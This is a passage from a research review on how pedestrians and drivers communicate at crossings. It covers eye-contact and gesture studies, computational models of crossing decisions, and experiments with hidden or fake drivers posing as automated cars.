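Rasouli and colleagues found that pedestrians used some form of non-verbal communication in more than 90% of cases in the driving videos they analysed. They counted looking at the traffic as communication, because a pedestrian who looks at an approaching car also shows that she wants to cross. Lee and colleagues found almost the same share of pedestrians looking but did not count looking as an explicit signal, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

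Rasouli and colleagues also report nods and hand gestures in 15% of cases. The 15% appears to be a share of the 162 responses to drivers they recorded, most of which were changes in movement, such as stopping or speeding up. Nods and gestures made up 24 of those responses, which is less than 4% of all 654 pedestrian samples and close to the rate in the three European cities. The cameras pointed out of the car, so the videos do not show whether drivers gestured back.

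Pedestrians mostly used these nods and gestures to thank the driver, to acknowledge something the driver had done, or to let the driver go first. A driver could not have told from most of these signals that the pedestrian was about to cross. Some pedestrians waved the driver on even after the driver had slowed down for them.

A broad definition also explains a high figure from the United States. Lee and Domeyer report that Pipkorn and others (2025) used a statistical model to find patterns in movement, gaze and waving during everyday encounters. In 60% of encounters, the driver and the pedestrian both gave cues. Usually both did so at the beginning and only one continued later. On this definition, a pedestrian who glances at a car as it slows down is presumably taking part in an exchange, even if nobody waves. The 60% figure is therefore compatible with a 4% rate of gestures by drivers.

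Pedestrians' own accounts give more importance to the driver. Sucha, Dostal and Risser (2017) combined focus groups and interviews with observations at marked crossings in the Czech city of Olomouc. *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that this study found eye contact, waves and flashed headlights to be important in pedestrians' decisions to cross. Yet Lee and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that pedestrians sometimes do not notice the driver.

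Both findings could be true, because people in a focus group are likely to remember the times a driver waved or glared at them, while an observer also records crossings that nobody would remember. In Olomouc, 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings, so pedestrians there also had good reason to look for a sign that a particular driver would stop.

### Slower cars and fewer rules

Uttley and colleagues, from the same project as Lee's team, used a similar app to observe people in a car park at Leeds railway station. In December 2017 they recorded 66 interactions between pedestrians and drivers, who were generally driving below 25 km/h.

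| | Six street sites (Lee and colleagues) | Car park (Uttley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | 6% | 17% |
| Driver made a hand gesture | 4% | 12% |
| Pedestrian looked towards the vehicle or driver | 89% | 65% |

Both drivers and pedestrians gestured about three times as often in the car park as on the streets. Drivers turned to look towards the pedestrian in 42 of the 52 interactions in which the observers could see the driver's head. Drivers used a vehicle signal in 11% of interactions, but that figure includes turn indicators, which drivers in a car park may use for other reasons.

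Low speed is one likely explanation for the extra gestures. At 50 km/h, a car 15 metres away arrives in 1.1 seconds, which leaves little time for the driver to wave and the pedestrian to respond. At 20 km/h it takes 2.7 seconds. Another likely explanation is the lack of clear rules. Markings and traffic law usually settle who has priority on a road, but in a car park people often have to work it out between themselves. Since the car park differed from the streets in both respects, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

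Two American studies suggest that the type of crossing matters. Pipkorn's team found that drivers and pedestrians were least likely to exchange cues while moving when they met at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the rules are clearest. In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) estimated what mattered to people from how they behaved. Distance and looks in both directions were important where people crossed away from a designated crossing, while pauses by the pedestrian, changes in acceleration and the time gap were important at designated crossings.

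Pedestrians at the zebra crossing in Munich gestured more often than those at most of Lee's other sites. They also had more drivers to thank, which may explain the difference even if markings make gestures unnecessary for crossing.

### What a pedestrian's look does to the driver

Most pedestrians look at an approaching car to judge what it will do. The driver can see them looking, which may affect whether he stops. Several teams have tested this by sending people to the roadside to look either at drivers or elsewhere.

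Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) ran the staring experiment mentioned earlier. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, two male and two female students waited at four pedestrian crossings on city streets. When a car approached, they looked either above the driver's head or at the driver's face until the car stopped or passed. They switched after every ten drivers and tested 2,560 drivers in total.

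According to Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues in *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, drivers stopped 55.1% of the time without the stare and 67.7% with it, so about one stare in eight stopped a driver who would otherwise have carried on. The Association for Psychological Science mistakenly gives 55% as the share who did not stop, which would make the effect nearly twice as large. But it also reports that 65% of drivers stopped for female pedestrians and 58% for male pedestrians, which fits only the smaller effect.

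Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, ran a similar experiment with 3,000 drivers on a two-lane road in Beijing with a 40 km/h limit. A male student stood beside the road without trying to cross and either sought eye contact with the driver or looked above the car. The team placed marks every five metres and timed each car between them to find where it began to slow.

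When the student sought eye contact, 48% of drivers began to slow while they were more than 30 metres away, compared with 25% when he did not. The share rose by about 25 percentage points among both men and women, although women began slowing earlier in both conditions. The median time to arrival at which drivers began to slow rose from 3.24 to 3.48 seconds. (Ren and colleagues reverse these two figures in one passage, but their conclusion and the distances support this order.)

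Hardly any of these drivers stopped, only three when the student sought eye contact and seven when he didn't. He gave them little reason to stop, since he never tried to cross. The experiment therefore shows that drivers slowed down earlier for a pedestrian who looked at them, but it doesn't show that they were more willing to yield.

It is also unclear how drivers could tell where the pedestrian was looking. If a pedestrian 30 metres away looks a metre above a driver's head instead of at his face, their gaze shifts by less than two degrees. In the experiments by Watt and colleagues, people became much worse at detecting small eye movements from more than about 15 metres away. The drivers in Beijing, and perhaps those in Guéguen's experiment, may have noticed the angle of the pedestrian's head, or a difference in posture or expression. The students knew when they were supposed to stare, so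 they may also have stood differently without meaning to.

### When looking away makes drivers slow down

An older experiment produced the opposite result. In Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975), trained pedestrians started to cross in front of ordinary drivers in 960 trials at two sites. In some trials, the pedestrians watched the oncoming car and tried to make eye contact. In others, they pretended to be busy with a wallet or a paper, then set off while looking straight across the road. Drivers slowed or stopped more for the pedestrians who did not look at the car. According to Bourquin and colleagues, the difference was statistically significant at one site and in the same direction at the other.

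The pedestrians working for Katz and colleagues had begun to cross, so drivers had to slow down for anyone who seemed not to have seen the car. But Guéguen's students were still waiting on the pavement, where a person who looks away may not want to cross. Staring at the driver made it clearer that they wanted to cross.

Guéguen's team counted the drivers who stopped, while Katz and colleagues measured changes in speed, so a driver who slowed down and then drove past could contribute to the effect they found. The interactions in the Leeds car park show why this difference matters.

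| Driver's response in the car park | Pedestrian looked towards the driver (43 interactions) | Pedestrian did not look (23 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same speed | 35% | 17% |
| Slowed without stopping | 28% | 65% |
| Stopped | 37% | 17% |

Drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who looked towards them, as in Guéguen's experiment. But they were more likely to slow down at all for pedestrians who did not look, as Katz and colleagues found. Uttley and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to decide clearly whether to stop or carry on, and that without it the driver slows down while finding out what the pedestrian will do.

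This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The team watched only 66 interactions and did not record exactly where the pedestrians were, which matters because a driver will stop for someone directly in front of the car regardless of where that person is looking. The observers also couldn't always tell whether pedestrians were looking at the driver or just toward the car.

Looking made no significant difference to who went first. Pedestrians went first in 67% of interactions when they looked and 61% when they did not. Being alone or in a group had a clearer effect. Drivers went ahead of 13 of the 48 lone pedestrians but none of the 18 groups.

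### Raising a hand or taking a step

Bourquin and colleagues asked whether blind pedestrians should turn their heads towards drivers, and found that doing so had no significant effect on yielding. One of the experimenters stood at crossings in Kalamazoo, Michigan, with a long white cane. At the entry to a roundabout, 35% of drivers yielded when he faced forwards and 29% when he turned towards the approaching car. At the exit, 10% yielded in either case. Turning his head also made no significant difference at two junctions with traffic lights.

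The team calculated that the roundabout trials had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate effect, and the effect in Guéguen's experiment was smaller than that. A white cane also changes how drivers interpret a look, because a driver who believes that a pedestrian is blind will not conclude from a turned head that she has seen the car.

Clearer signals worked much better. In further trials at the roundabout exit, 65% of drivers yielded when the experimenter held up his hand, and all yielded when he swung the cane and took one step off the kerb. Uttley and colleagues cite a similar result from Crowley-Koch and others (2011), who observed ten uncontrolled crossings in the United States. Drivers there yielded 12% of the time on average, and up to 45% when pedestrians held out an arm or raised a hand.

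A pedestrian can therefore influence a driver as well as try to read his intentions. She may feel safer if she sees him look at her, as Onkhar and colleagues found in their videos. She can also stare, raise a hand or step forward to persuade him to stop, even if she can't see his face.

Guéguen and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken the stare as an order to stop, or that it briefly made the encounter friendlier. Both explanations depend on a person noticing and responding to the stare, so neither gives a pedestrian reason to expect the same response when the driver's seat is empty.

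## How the cues combine into a decision

A pedestrian often has several cues to weigh at once, such as the car slowing, a glimpse of the driver's face, and her memory that few drivers stop on this road. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each cue should change her estimate of the chance that the car will yield.

### A worked example with invented numbers

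Suppose a pedestrian starts by thinking that a car is as likely to yield as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that drivers who are going to yield are three times as likely to look at her as drivers who aren't. If the driver looks at her and she can't infer anything from the car's motion, Bayes' rule triples the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the car will yield.

Now suppose the car is braking in a way that is 20 times as likely from a car that will yield as from one that won't. The braking alone raises the odds that it will yield to 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. A look from the driver raises them further to 60 to 1, or 98%. The look adds only three percentage points here, compared with 25 when the car's motion was uninformative.

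The table adds a case in which she sees the driver looking elsewhere. It assumes that 60% of drivers who yield look at her, compared with 20% of those who don't. All these numbers are illustrative.

| What she sees of the driver | Motion uninformative | Braking favours yielding 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looking at her | 75% | 98% |
| No driver visible | 50% | 95% |
| Driver looking elsewhere | 33% | 91% |

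If she can't see a driver, she can't be reassured by seeing him look at her or discouraged by seeing him look elsewhere. The example therefore predicts a larger effect in experiments that compare a hidden driver with an attentive one than in experiments that compare a hidden driver with an ordinary mix of drivers. It also predicts that hiding the driver will matter most when the car's motion is ambiguous.

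If the car has no driver, rather than one hidden by reflections, the pedestrian may also start with different odds, which could make her more or less willing to cross depending on what she believes about driverless cars. If she believes four out of five of them yield, she starts at 80%, which is higher than a look from the driver would have taken her from even odds. If she believes only one in five does, she starts at 20%, and the same braking takes her to 83% instead of the 95% she would reach from even odds.

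The example multiplies the two pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and they probably aren't. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has usually looked at her, so once she has seen the braking, she may learn less from the look than she does in the example. She could also learn more if the look begins when the braking does, as in some of the online videos by Onkhar and colleagues, because it may then show that the car is slowing for her.

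To decide, the pedestrian also needs a threshold. If she will step out only when she is 90% sure the car will yield, she needs odds of 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, she needs the motion to favour yielding by 9 to 1 without a look, but only by 3 to 1 with one. The look therefore changes her decision from waiting to crossing only when the motion evidence falls between those values.

A look from the driver could still change when the pedestrian starts to cross. Suppose each half-second of braking she watches doubles her estimate of the odds that the car will yield. She then reaches 9 to 1 in about 1.6 seconds without a look, and in 0.8 seconds if the driver looked at her at the start. By the time the car has stopped, she might be almost equally sure in both cases, but the look would have let her set off earlier. A study that records only whether people cross could miss this difference.

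### Evidence that builds up over time

Trommler and colleagues applied a drift-diffusion model to judgements of braking. In this model, evidence builds up until a person responds. Other researchers have applied evidence-accumulation models like this one to the decision to cross.

The virtual reality experiment mentioned earlier, in which 20 people pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, comes from *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019). Each participant wore a headset and stood at a zebra crossing on a two-lane road 5.85 metres wide. When they turned to look for traffic, a car appeared between two and seven seconds away, travelling at 25 or 50 km/h. It kept its speed, braked to a stop, or slowed to 5 km/h and continued past. When they pressed the button, their viewpoint moved across the road at walking pace.

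The model has two inputs. The first is the car's time to arrival, compared with a reference value of 2.4 seconds. Giles and colleagues describe this value as the time needed to cross, but at the walking pace they used, a pedestrian would cover only about 3 metres in that time, roughly the width of the nearer lane. The second input is the rate at which the time to arrival is changing, compared with the rate for a car braking just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian's path. A long time to arrival and firm braking both push the evidence towards crossing.

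Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, developed the approach further. In their version, the evidence changes from moment to moment according to

change in evidence = input from the car − fading of earlier evidence + random noise

The model's input is the car's time to arrival in seconds, adjusted for its distance and braking. The expected speed in the model is 50 km/h. With the values that best fitted the data, a car 4.6 seconds away counts as 4.6 seconds away at 50 km/h, but as only 2.9 seconds away at 25 km/h. This adjustment reproduces people's greater willingness to cross in front of faster cars when the time gap is the same.

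The model then compares the adjusted time with a neutral point of 1.64 seconds. Evidence for crossing tends to grow when the time is above this point and shrink when it is below. A ceiling on the input keeps the evidence from jumping to its limit when the car stops and the time to arrival becomes infinite. The simulated pedestrian starts crossing when the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed threshold. Because of the noise, this happens at a different moment each time, so the model predicts a spread of crossing times for each approach.

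The model's crossing times in front of a yielding car also fall into two groups, early and late, as Tian and colleagues observed in people. One of the approaches in the headset experiment shows why. A car starts 64 metres away at 50 km/h and brakes evenly from the start, stopping 4 metres short of the pedestrian. Its time to arrival still falls from 4.6 seconds to about 2.2 over roughly the first six seconds, then rises steeply and is back above four seconds shortly before the car stops. The evidence therefore favours crossing at the beginning and the end, and is weakest in between.

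Pekkanen and colleagues found that people crossed in front of braking cars sooner than time to arrival alone would predict. They take this as evidence that pedestrians recognise the intention to yield, but accept that recognising it is, to some extent, equivalent to estimating the car's deceleration. The model represents the intention only as a number calculated from the car's motion, and a pedestrian could respond to braking without thinking about the driver.

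The team tested the model on new data from an experiment in which 40 people could walk across a single lane between two simulated cars. They kept nearly all the model's values from the headset experiment. When the second car yielded without signalling, the predicted crossing times differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.44 seconds. The model also consistently predicted some crossings in short gaps that almost nobody took.

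For half of these participants, the second car in some trials flashed its headlights three times as it began to brake. People crossed sooner when it did, and the best-fitting model treated the flashes as equivalent to 0.94 seconds of extra time to arrival. Because the model's input has a ceiling, the flashes add less when the car's motion already favours crossing. They raise the input about ten times as much at the neutral point as they do five seconds beyond it. The observed crossing times broadly matched this pattern, with the flashes making the most difference in the shorter gaps. This resembles the Bayesian example, where a look mattered most when the motion was uninformative.

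### One judgement or two

Pedestrians could make two separate judgements, "I can get across in time" and "the car is stopping for me", and combine them into a decision. Giles and colleagues built a model with an accumulator for each judgement and a third for the decision. At first it fitted the data worse than a model with a single accumulator that added the cues together. It fitted slightly better once each accumulator had its own level of noise, but it reproduced no pattern that the single-accumulator model had missed.

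The single-accumulator model even reproduced the three groups of crossing times seen when the car slowed to 5 km/h without stopping, including the few people who waited until it had passed. A single judgement could therefore explain the crossing times, although people may still make two separate ones.

Markkula and others (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, gave both road users a richer form of reasoning. Each simulated road user perceives the other through noise, infers what the other is likely to do, evaluates its own possible actions on that basis, and accumulates evidence for acting. This description comes from *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 publications on accumulation models in traffic. When Markkula's team removed parts of the model to see what each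 contributed, only versions with both Bayesian perception and accumulation reproduced the two groups of crossing times.

Other results make it less certain that accumulation is the right mechanism. Of the seven publications in the review that compare accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold, five favour accumulation. But the only one about pedestrians, by Tian and others (2025), favours a threshold model. It reused an existing accumulation model without refitting it, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions* (Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser, 2024) compared several drift-diffusion models, and which one performed best depended on the statistical criterion. Bontje and colleagues disclose that 23 of the 28 publications share an author with their review, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers.

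In accumulation models, the absence of a driver can affect a crossing in several ways. The pedestrian's evidence could start further from the threshold because she doubts that the car will yield, or she could set a higher threshold because she is more cautious. In a model with one threshold, as in the work of Giles and Pekkanen, these changes have the same effect on crossing times. If she crossed later in front of an empty car, the delay would not show whether she expected the car to drive on or wanted to be surer than usual.

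### A simulated pedestrian that learns when to cross

In accumulation models, researchers specify how a pedestrian turns evidence into a decision. Wang and colleagues (2024) instead specified what a pedestrian can see and wants, and had a computer find the best behaviour by trial and error. They call the result "boundedly optimal", meaning the best a pedestrian could do with imperfect eyesight.

In one model, a simulated pedestrian judges a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. Small errors in this angle cause large errors in distance, and the distance error grows faster than the distance. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses into a running estimate of the car's position and speed, then decides whether to cross. She earns 20 points for crossing, loses 20 for a collision, and receives a small penalty for delay. She also receives a penalty for crossing in front of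 a looming car, and this penalty is larger the sooner the car would arrive.

The team compared four versions of the simulated pedestrian with the crossing times that Giles and colleagues had collected. The version with perfect vision and no dislike of looming immediately took every gap it could survive, and its average crossing times differed from real people's by 2.9 seconds. The version with only the dislike of looming was more willing to cross as gaps lengthened and set off sooner when a yielding car stopped further away, but the car's speed didn't affect which gaps it accepted. In the version with only blurred vision, the car's speed affected which gaps the pedestrian accepted, but a yielding car's stopping distance didn't affect when the pedestrian set off.

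Only the version with both reproduced all four behaviours the team was looking for, including the tendency to set off sooner in front of a yielding car that had approached slowly. Its average crossing times were within 0.34 seconds of people's when the researchers fitted two values to each participant, and within 0.36 seconds when they used the same two values for everyone.

The researchers can't fully explain why the best policy looks like this. They think the simulated pedestrian crosses more readily in front of faster cars at a given time gap because its estimates of arrival time vary more for slower cars, which makes caution worthwhile. They also found that more visual noise usually made the pedestrian cross slightly sooner, even though one with perfect vision crossed soonest. Which policy is best also depends on the points the researchers chose, and people may value time and safety differently.

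In September 2026, another team, led by a different Wang, extended the approach to roads with several lanes and moving traffic. In their model, the pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back, and reconsiders every 0.3 seconds. She sees at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 metres, and estimates their distance, speed and acceleration from noisy observations. The rewards penalise collisions heavily, and near misses, delay and running more lightly.

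The team reports that the model reproduces ten behaviours, including the four from 2024, hesitating in dense traffic, accepting shorter gaps after a long wait, and turning back after setting off. Two of the ten, crossing in one go and crossing lane by lane, are opposite outcomes of the same measurement, so counting them separately slightly overstates the total.

| Behaviour | Pekkanen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
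|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts longer gaps more often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At the same time gap, crosses more readily in front of a faster car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets off sooner if a yielding car approached slowly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets off sooner if a yielding car stops further away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets off sooner if the car flashes its headlights | Yes | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Hesitates, turns back or crosses lane by lane | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes |

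A "yes" for the 2026 model mostly means that behaviour changed in the same direction as in people, not necessarily by the same amount. Vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 test crossings, compared with 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in the same driving simulator. The lower rate is still far higher than that of real pedestrians.

During training, cars did not yield to pedestrians and slowed only for traffic lights, congestion and other vehicles. The simulated pedestrian still learned to set off sooner in front of slow cars and cars that stopped further away. It didn't need to infer that a driver was stopping for it, because crossing in front of a slow or distant car is safer whatever the driver intends. People who behave in the same way may be recognising an intention to yield, but their behaviour alone doesn't prove it.

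### Signals as moves in a game

These learning models treat the car as something that moves regardless of what the pedestrian does. In game theory, each road user's best choice depends on the other's. A driver may slow down because a pedestrian looks determined to cross, and she may look determined because she expects him to slow. According to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers have used game theory to model how pedestrians and vehicles negotiate the right of way.

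In such a game, a signal is worth believing only if the sender has a reason to be honest. A pedestrian should therefore trust a wave more than a glance away. A driver gains little by waving her across and then driving at her, but a driver who wants to go first might gain by pretending not to have seen her, because she would then have to wait.

Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024), in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, included eye contact and gestures in a game of this kind, though between two vehicles. One vehicle is trying to change lanes in front of another, with no certainty that the other's driver is paying attention or is willing to make room. Eye contact is evidence about attention, gestures are evidence about willingness, and acceleration provides evidence without a deliberate signal. The lane-changing vehicle uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates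 of attention and willingness.

In the simulation, 60% of attentive drivers are willing to make room. Willing drivers make a friendly gesture 80% of the time and unwilling ones 20%. Given those rates, a friendly gesture should raise the probability that an attentive driver is willing to make room from 60% to 86%.

The simulations covered 30,000 encounters for each combination of rules and signals. When the vehicles had information about each other's preferences and limits, such as how hard the other could comfortably brake, most of the benefit came from reading acceleration. When they didn't, deliberate signals brought more of the benefit. Both the sender and the receiver gained on average, so selfish drivers would have a reason to signal and to pay attention to signals. But communication also encouraged risk-taking. When the vehicles lacked information about each other, it reduced crashes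 by 36% but increased near misses by 17%.

No people took part, and the researchers chose how reliable each deliberate signal would be. The simulation therefore shows that eye contact and gestures could help when other information is poor, but not how much they help a pedestrian, who has more to lose in a collision than a driver does.

### Good fits without a driver

None of these pedestrian models takes the driver's presence, head direction, gaze or gestures as an input. The closest input is the headlight flash in the model by Pekkanen and colleagues, but that signal comes from the car. Bontje and colleagues note that accumulation models of traffic rely mainly on movement and visual information, although real decisions probably involve social cues too. Wang and colleagues (2026) also say that their model leaves out gaze and how people infer intentions.

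The models still predict average crossing times to within about half a second, which supports the view that the car's motion nearly always gives pedestrians enough information to decide. A pedestrian who used only the car's distance, speed and braking could behave much as people did in these experiments. We can explain why some people set off early and others wait for the car to stop without assuming that they look for the driver.

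The experiments varied the car's motion and, in one case, its headlights, but not the driver. A cue that stays the same in every trial can't explain why people cross sooner in some trials than in others. If it made everyone slightly bolder or more cautious, the fitted threshold or another fitted value would include that effect. A model that leaves out the driver could therefore fit the data well even if people would have behaved differently in front of an attentive driver.

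A good fit doesn't show which information people used. The accumulation model by Pekkanen and colleagues and the learning model from 2024 both used headset data from the same 20 people. Their average errors were 0.37 and 0.34 seconds, although they describe very different mental processes. Pekkanen and colleagues warn that participants may have relied on other information that varied with the quantities in their model.

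Drivers tend to look at the pedestrians they slow down for, so on a street it could be hard to separate the effect of a driver's look from that of the braking. Researchers modeling when drivers brake for the car in front have met the same problem. That car's brake lights usually come on just before it starts to look larger to the driver behind, and Bontje and colleagues report that estimates of the lights' effect range from large to none. They recommend experiments that separate the two cues.

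An equivalent experiment with pedestrians would show the same approaches, including some with ambiguous motion, with an attentive driver, an inattentive driver and no driver. Researchers could then add a term for the driver to an accumulation model and test it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. They could express the effect of a driver's look as seconds of extra time to arrival, as Pekkanen and colleagues did for the headlights. A value close to zero, even for ambiguous approaches, would be much stronger evidence that motion is enough than a good fit to experiments that never varied the driver.

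## Experiments that hide, distract or remove the driver

If pedestrians depend on the driver, they should cross differently when the driver's seat is empty or the person in it is reading a newspaper. Researchers have tested this with hidden drivers, people who only pretend to drive, and simulated cars with nobody inside. In most of these experiments, people crossed much as they would in front of an attentive driver, although some felt less safe.

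### An apparently driverless car at Stanford

Rothenbücher and colleagues drove their car, with its costumed driver, on the Stanford campus on three days in winter 2015 and filmed 67 people who met it. Forty-nine met it at a car park exit, where cars cross a pavement and pedestrians have the right of way. The other 18, mainly cyclists, met it at a traffic circle. The car had stickers on its bonnet and doors that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

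On the first day the hidden driver drove cautiously. On the second day he approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The team wanted to imitate an automated car that did not detect pedestrians reliably.

Nearly all of the 67 people walked in front of the car as usual, and only two clearly avoided it, by walking round it. Both did so on the second day, when the car restarted after stopping, and both looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. Other pedestrians slowed down or paused when the car moved again. One said afterwards that they had waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, and stopped because it seemed about to set off.

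The team had predicted that pedestrians would search for the missing driver, and many turned their heads to look. But they searched repeatedly only when the car behaved oddly. When the car stopped and stayed still, people crossed without the exchange of looks that was assumed to come first.

Interviewers spoke to 30 pedestrians after they had crossed. Twenty-four (80%) said they had noticed that there was no driver, four were unsure, and two had not noticed. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself. Of the 22 who answered a question about whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said it had. Some still felt uneasy, and one said that crossing had been riskier than they realised "because nobody is behind the wheel".

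The main weakness is that the team never drove the same car with the driver visible. People may also walk round an ordinary car that jerks forward as they step out, so the two who walked round this one could have been reacting to the jerk alone. The sample is also small. If both people were at the car park exit, they made up 4% of the pedestrians there, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The 80% who noticed the empty seat may be too high a figure as well, because interviewers explained the purpose of the study before the questions, and people who found the car interesting may have been more willing to be interviewed.

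### Hidden drivers in everyday traffic

In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) hid the driver of a car in everyday traffic and gave pedestrians no signal apart from the car's motion. Some pedestrians were surprised by the car and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. A companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), reports that the car was stopping at a crosswalk and people crossed with little hesitation.

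Pedestrians in Moore and colleagues' study crossed without a signal from the driver, so the team argues that a car's motion may be enough in routine encounters. They were responding to the claim that automated cars need lights or displays to make up for the loss of eye contact and gestures.

This is good evidence that pedestrians don't need eye contact to cross. It is weaker evidence that they would ignore an empty seat if they saw it, because some of them never saw it. The car also stopped, which is about the clearest sign of yielding a driver can give. The word "routine" limits the argument, which does not cover a car that creeps forward or restarts.

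*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li and others, 2020) included a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands. Pedestrians changed their behaviour when the driver was hidden. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at a normal car for less time. People in a group may have pointed the car out to one another, so they could have looked longer out of curiosity more than caution.

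*Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (Harkin et al., 2025) compared a car whose driver was hidden with an ordinary car at a junction with traffic lights in Munich. The researchers filmed cyclists and pedestrians crossing in front of the car as it turned, and surveyed them afterwards.

According to Lee and Domeyer, pedestrians started crossing sooner in front of the apparently driverless car and turned their heads towards it more often, both during and after crossing. The pedestrians did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7% correctly identified the car as automated. If only those people changed their behaviour, the effect on them must have been about five times the average across all pedestrians. Alternatively, the car's appearance or the way it drove may have affected people who did not realise it was automated. Harkin and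 colleagues allowed for differences in the car's motion, which was particularly important for how people behaved.

If the empty seat had made people hesitate, they would probably have started later, not earlier. But traffic lights also signalled when people could go, so the result may not apply to an uncontrolled crossing.

### How many people notice the empty seat

At Stanford, 80% of interviewees noticed that the driver was missing, while in Munich fewer than one in five identified the car as automated. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the difference. In the study, 37 people cycled a 530-metre route on the Delft University of Technology campus, where a Toyota Yaris approached the cycle path at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres short of it. The driver was visible on half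 the laps and hidden by a seat costume on the rest.

For the first four laps, participants had no instructions about the car. Interviewers then asked them what they had looked at and whether anything had stood out. Eleven people (30%) mentioned that there had been no driver, 19 talked about a driver without saying that he was ever missing, and seven did not mention a driver at all. Some may have noticed the empty seat and not thought to mention it, so 30% is a minimum for the share who noticed.

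Before the next four laps, the researchers told participants that the car could drive itself and asked them to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver". Participants were right in 127 of 136 trials (93%). (Lee and Domeyer report 98%, but the counts in the original paper give 93%.) Most cyclists could therefore see whether somebody was at the wheel of a slow, nearby car, but had not been checking.

The instructions also changed how participants rode. In the last ten seconds before passing the car, they looked at it for 45% of the time, up from 27%. They also slowed down a little more, whether or not there was a driver. This extra slowing seems to have come from the effort of looking for a driver, though an experimenter who saw only these later laps might have attributed it to fear of an automated car. The laps with instructions always came second, so practice or tiredness could also have played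 a part.

Props probably raised the share of people who noticed the missing driver in some earlier studies. Berge and colleagues quote Moore's team as thinking that few pedestrians would have noticed without them. But stickers and dummy sensors alone may not convince people that a car is driving itself. When Li and others showed 101 people online videos of hidden-driver cars, only noticing that there was no driver significantly predicted that belief.

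Someone who says "there was no driver" may have been unable to see into the car. Berge and colleagues describe an experiment by Hensch and others (2020) in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% noticed the driver when there was one, probably because of reflections on the windscreen. The Stanford car never had a visible driver, so there is no way to tell how many of the 24 people who reported an empty seat could see that it was empty and how many just couldn't see inside.

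### Fake drivers and newspapers

*Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment whose full results Malmsten Lundgren and others published in 2017. The researchers fitted a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left, where drivers in Sweden normally sit, so that the person in that seat seemed to be driving. On a dead-end street at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, 13 pedestrians encountered the car while the fake driver looked for eye contact, talked on the phone or read a newspaper. In the last two encounters, the left seat was empty.

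In some encounters, the car approached at 7 km/h without slowing, and pedestrians turned to the experimenter as soon as crossing would have felt uncomfortable. In others, they faced the experimenter until the car had stopped about 2 metres from an imaginary zebra crossing, then turned round and said whether they would cross. They were less willing to cross when the driver was inattentive, and eye contact with the driver made them feel calmer.

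This experiment shows a clearer effect of the driver than most of the others, partly because the car had already stopped when the pedestrians turned round. They had not seen it brake, so the person at the wheel was their best clue to what it would do next. Pedestrians on a street have usually watched the car approach, and they also have to step into the road, which none of the 13 pedestrians in this experiment did.

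The experiment is weaker evidence about empty cars. Pedestrians always saw the empty seat last, after an introductory encounter in which a fake driver tried to make eye contact and six more encounters with him. The real driver was also still visible on the right, so a pedestrian who looked carefully would have seen him and might have guessed that he was driving.

In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) also used a fake driver, while a passenger steered with a joystick. On a closed road, 24 people encountered five versions of the car. The driver was attentive in one and reading a newspaper in another. In two more he was inattentive and the car had "self-driving" signs, on the roof in one version and on the bonnet and door in the other. The fifth was a traditional vehicle. Each version approached from the left and from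 the right, and either stopped or carried on, which made 20 scenarios.

Participants experienced each scenario once, in random order. The team measured the critical gap, the shortest gap in which a person would still start to cross, and asked participants how stressed they felt. Neither measure differed significantly between the five versions. Yet most participants noticed the differences in the car's appearance and later said these had influenced them.

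According to a trade summary by eDriving, 83% of participants realised before deciding whether to cross that the driver was doing something other than driving, and about 29% felt more doubtful than they would have in front of a traditional vehicle. *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) reports that participants named the car's speed and distance as the most important criteria for crossing.

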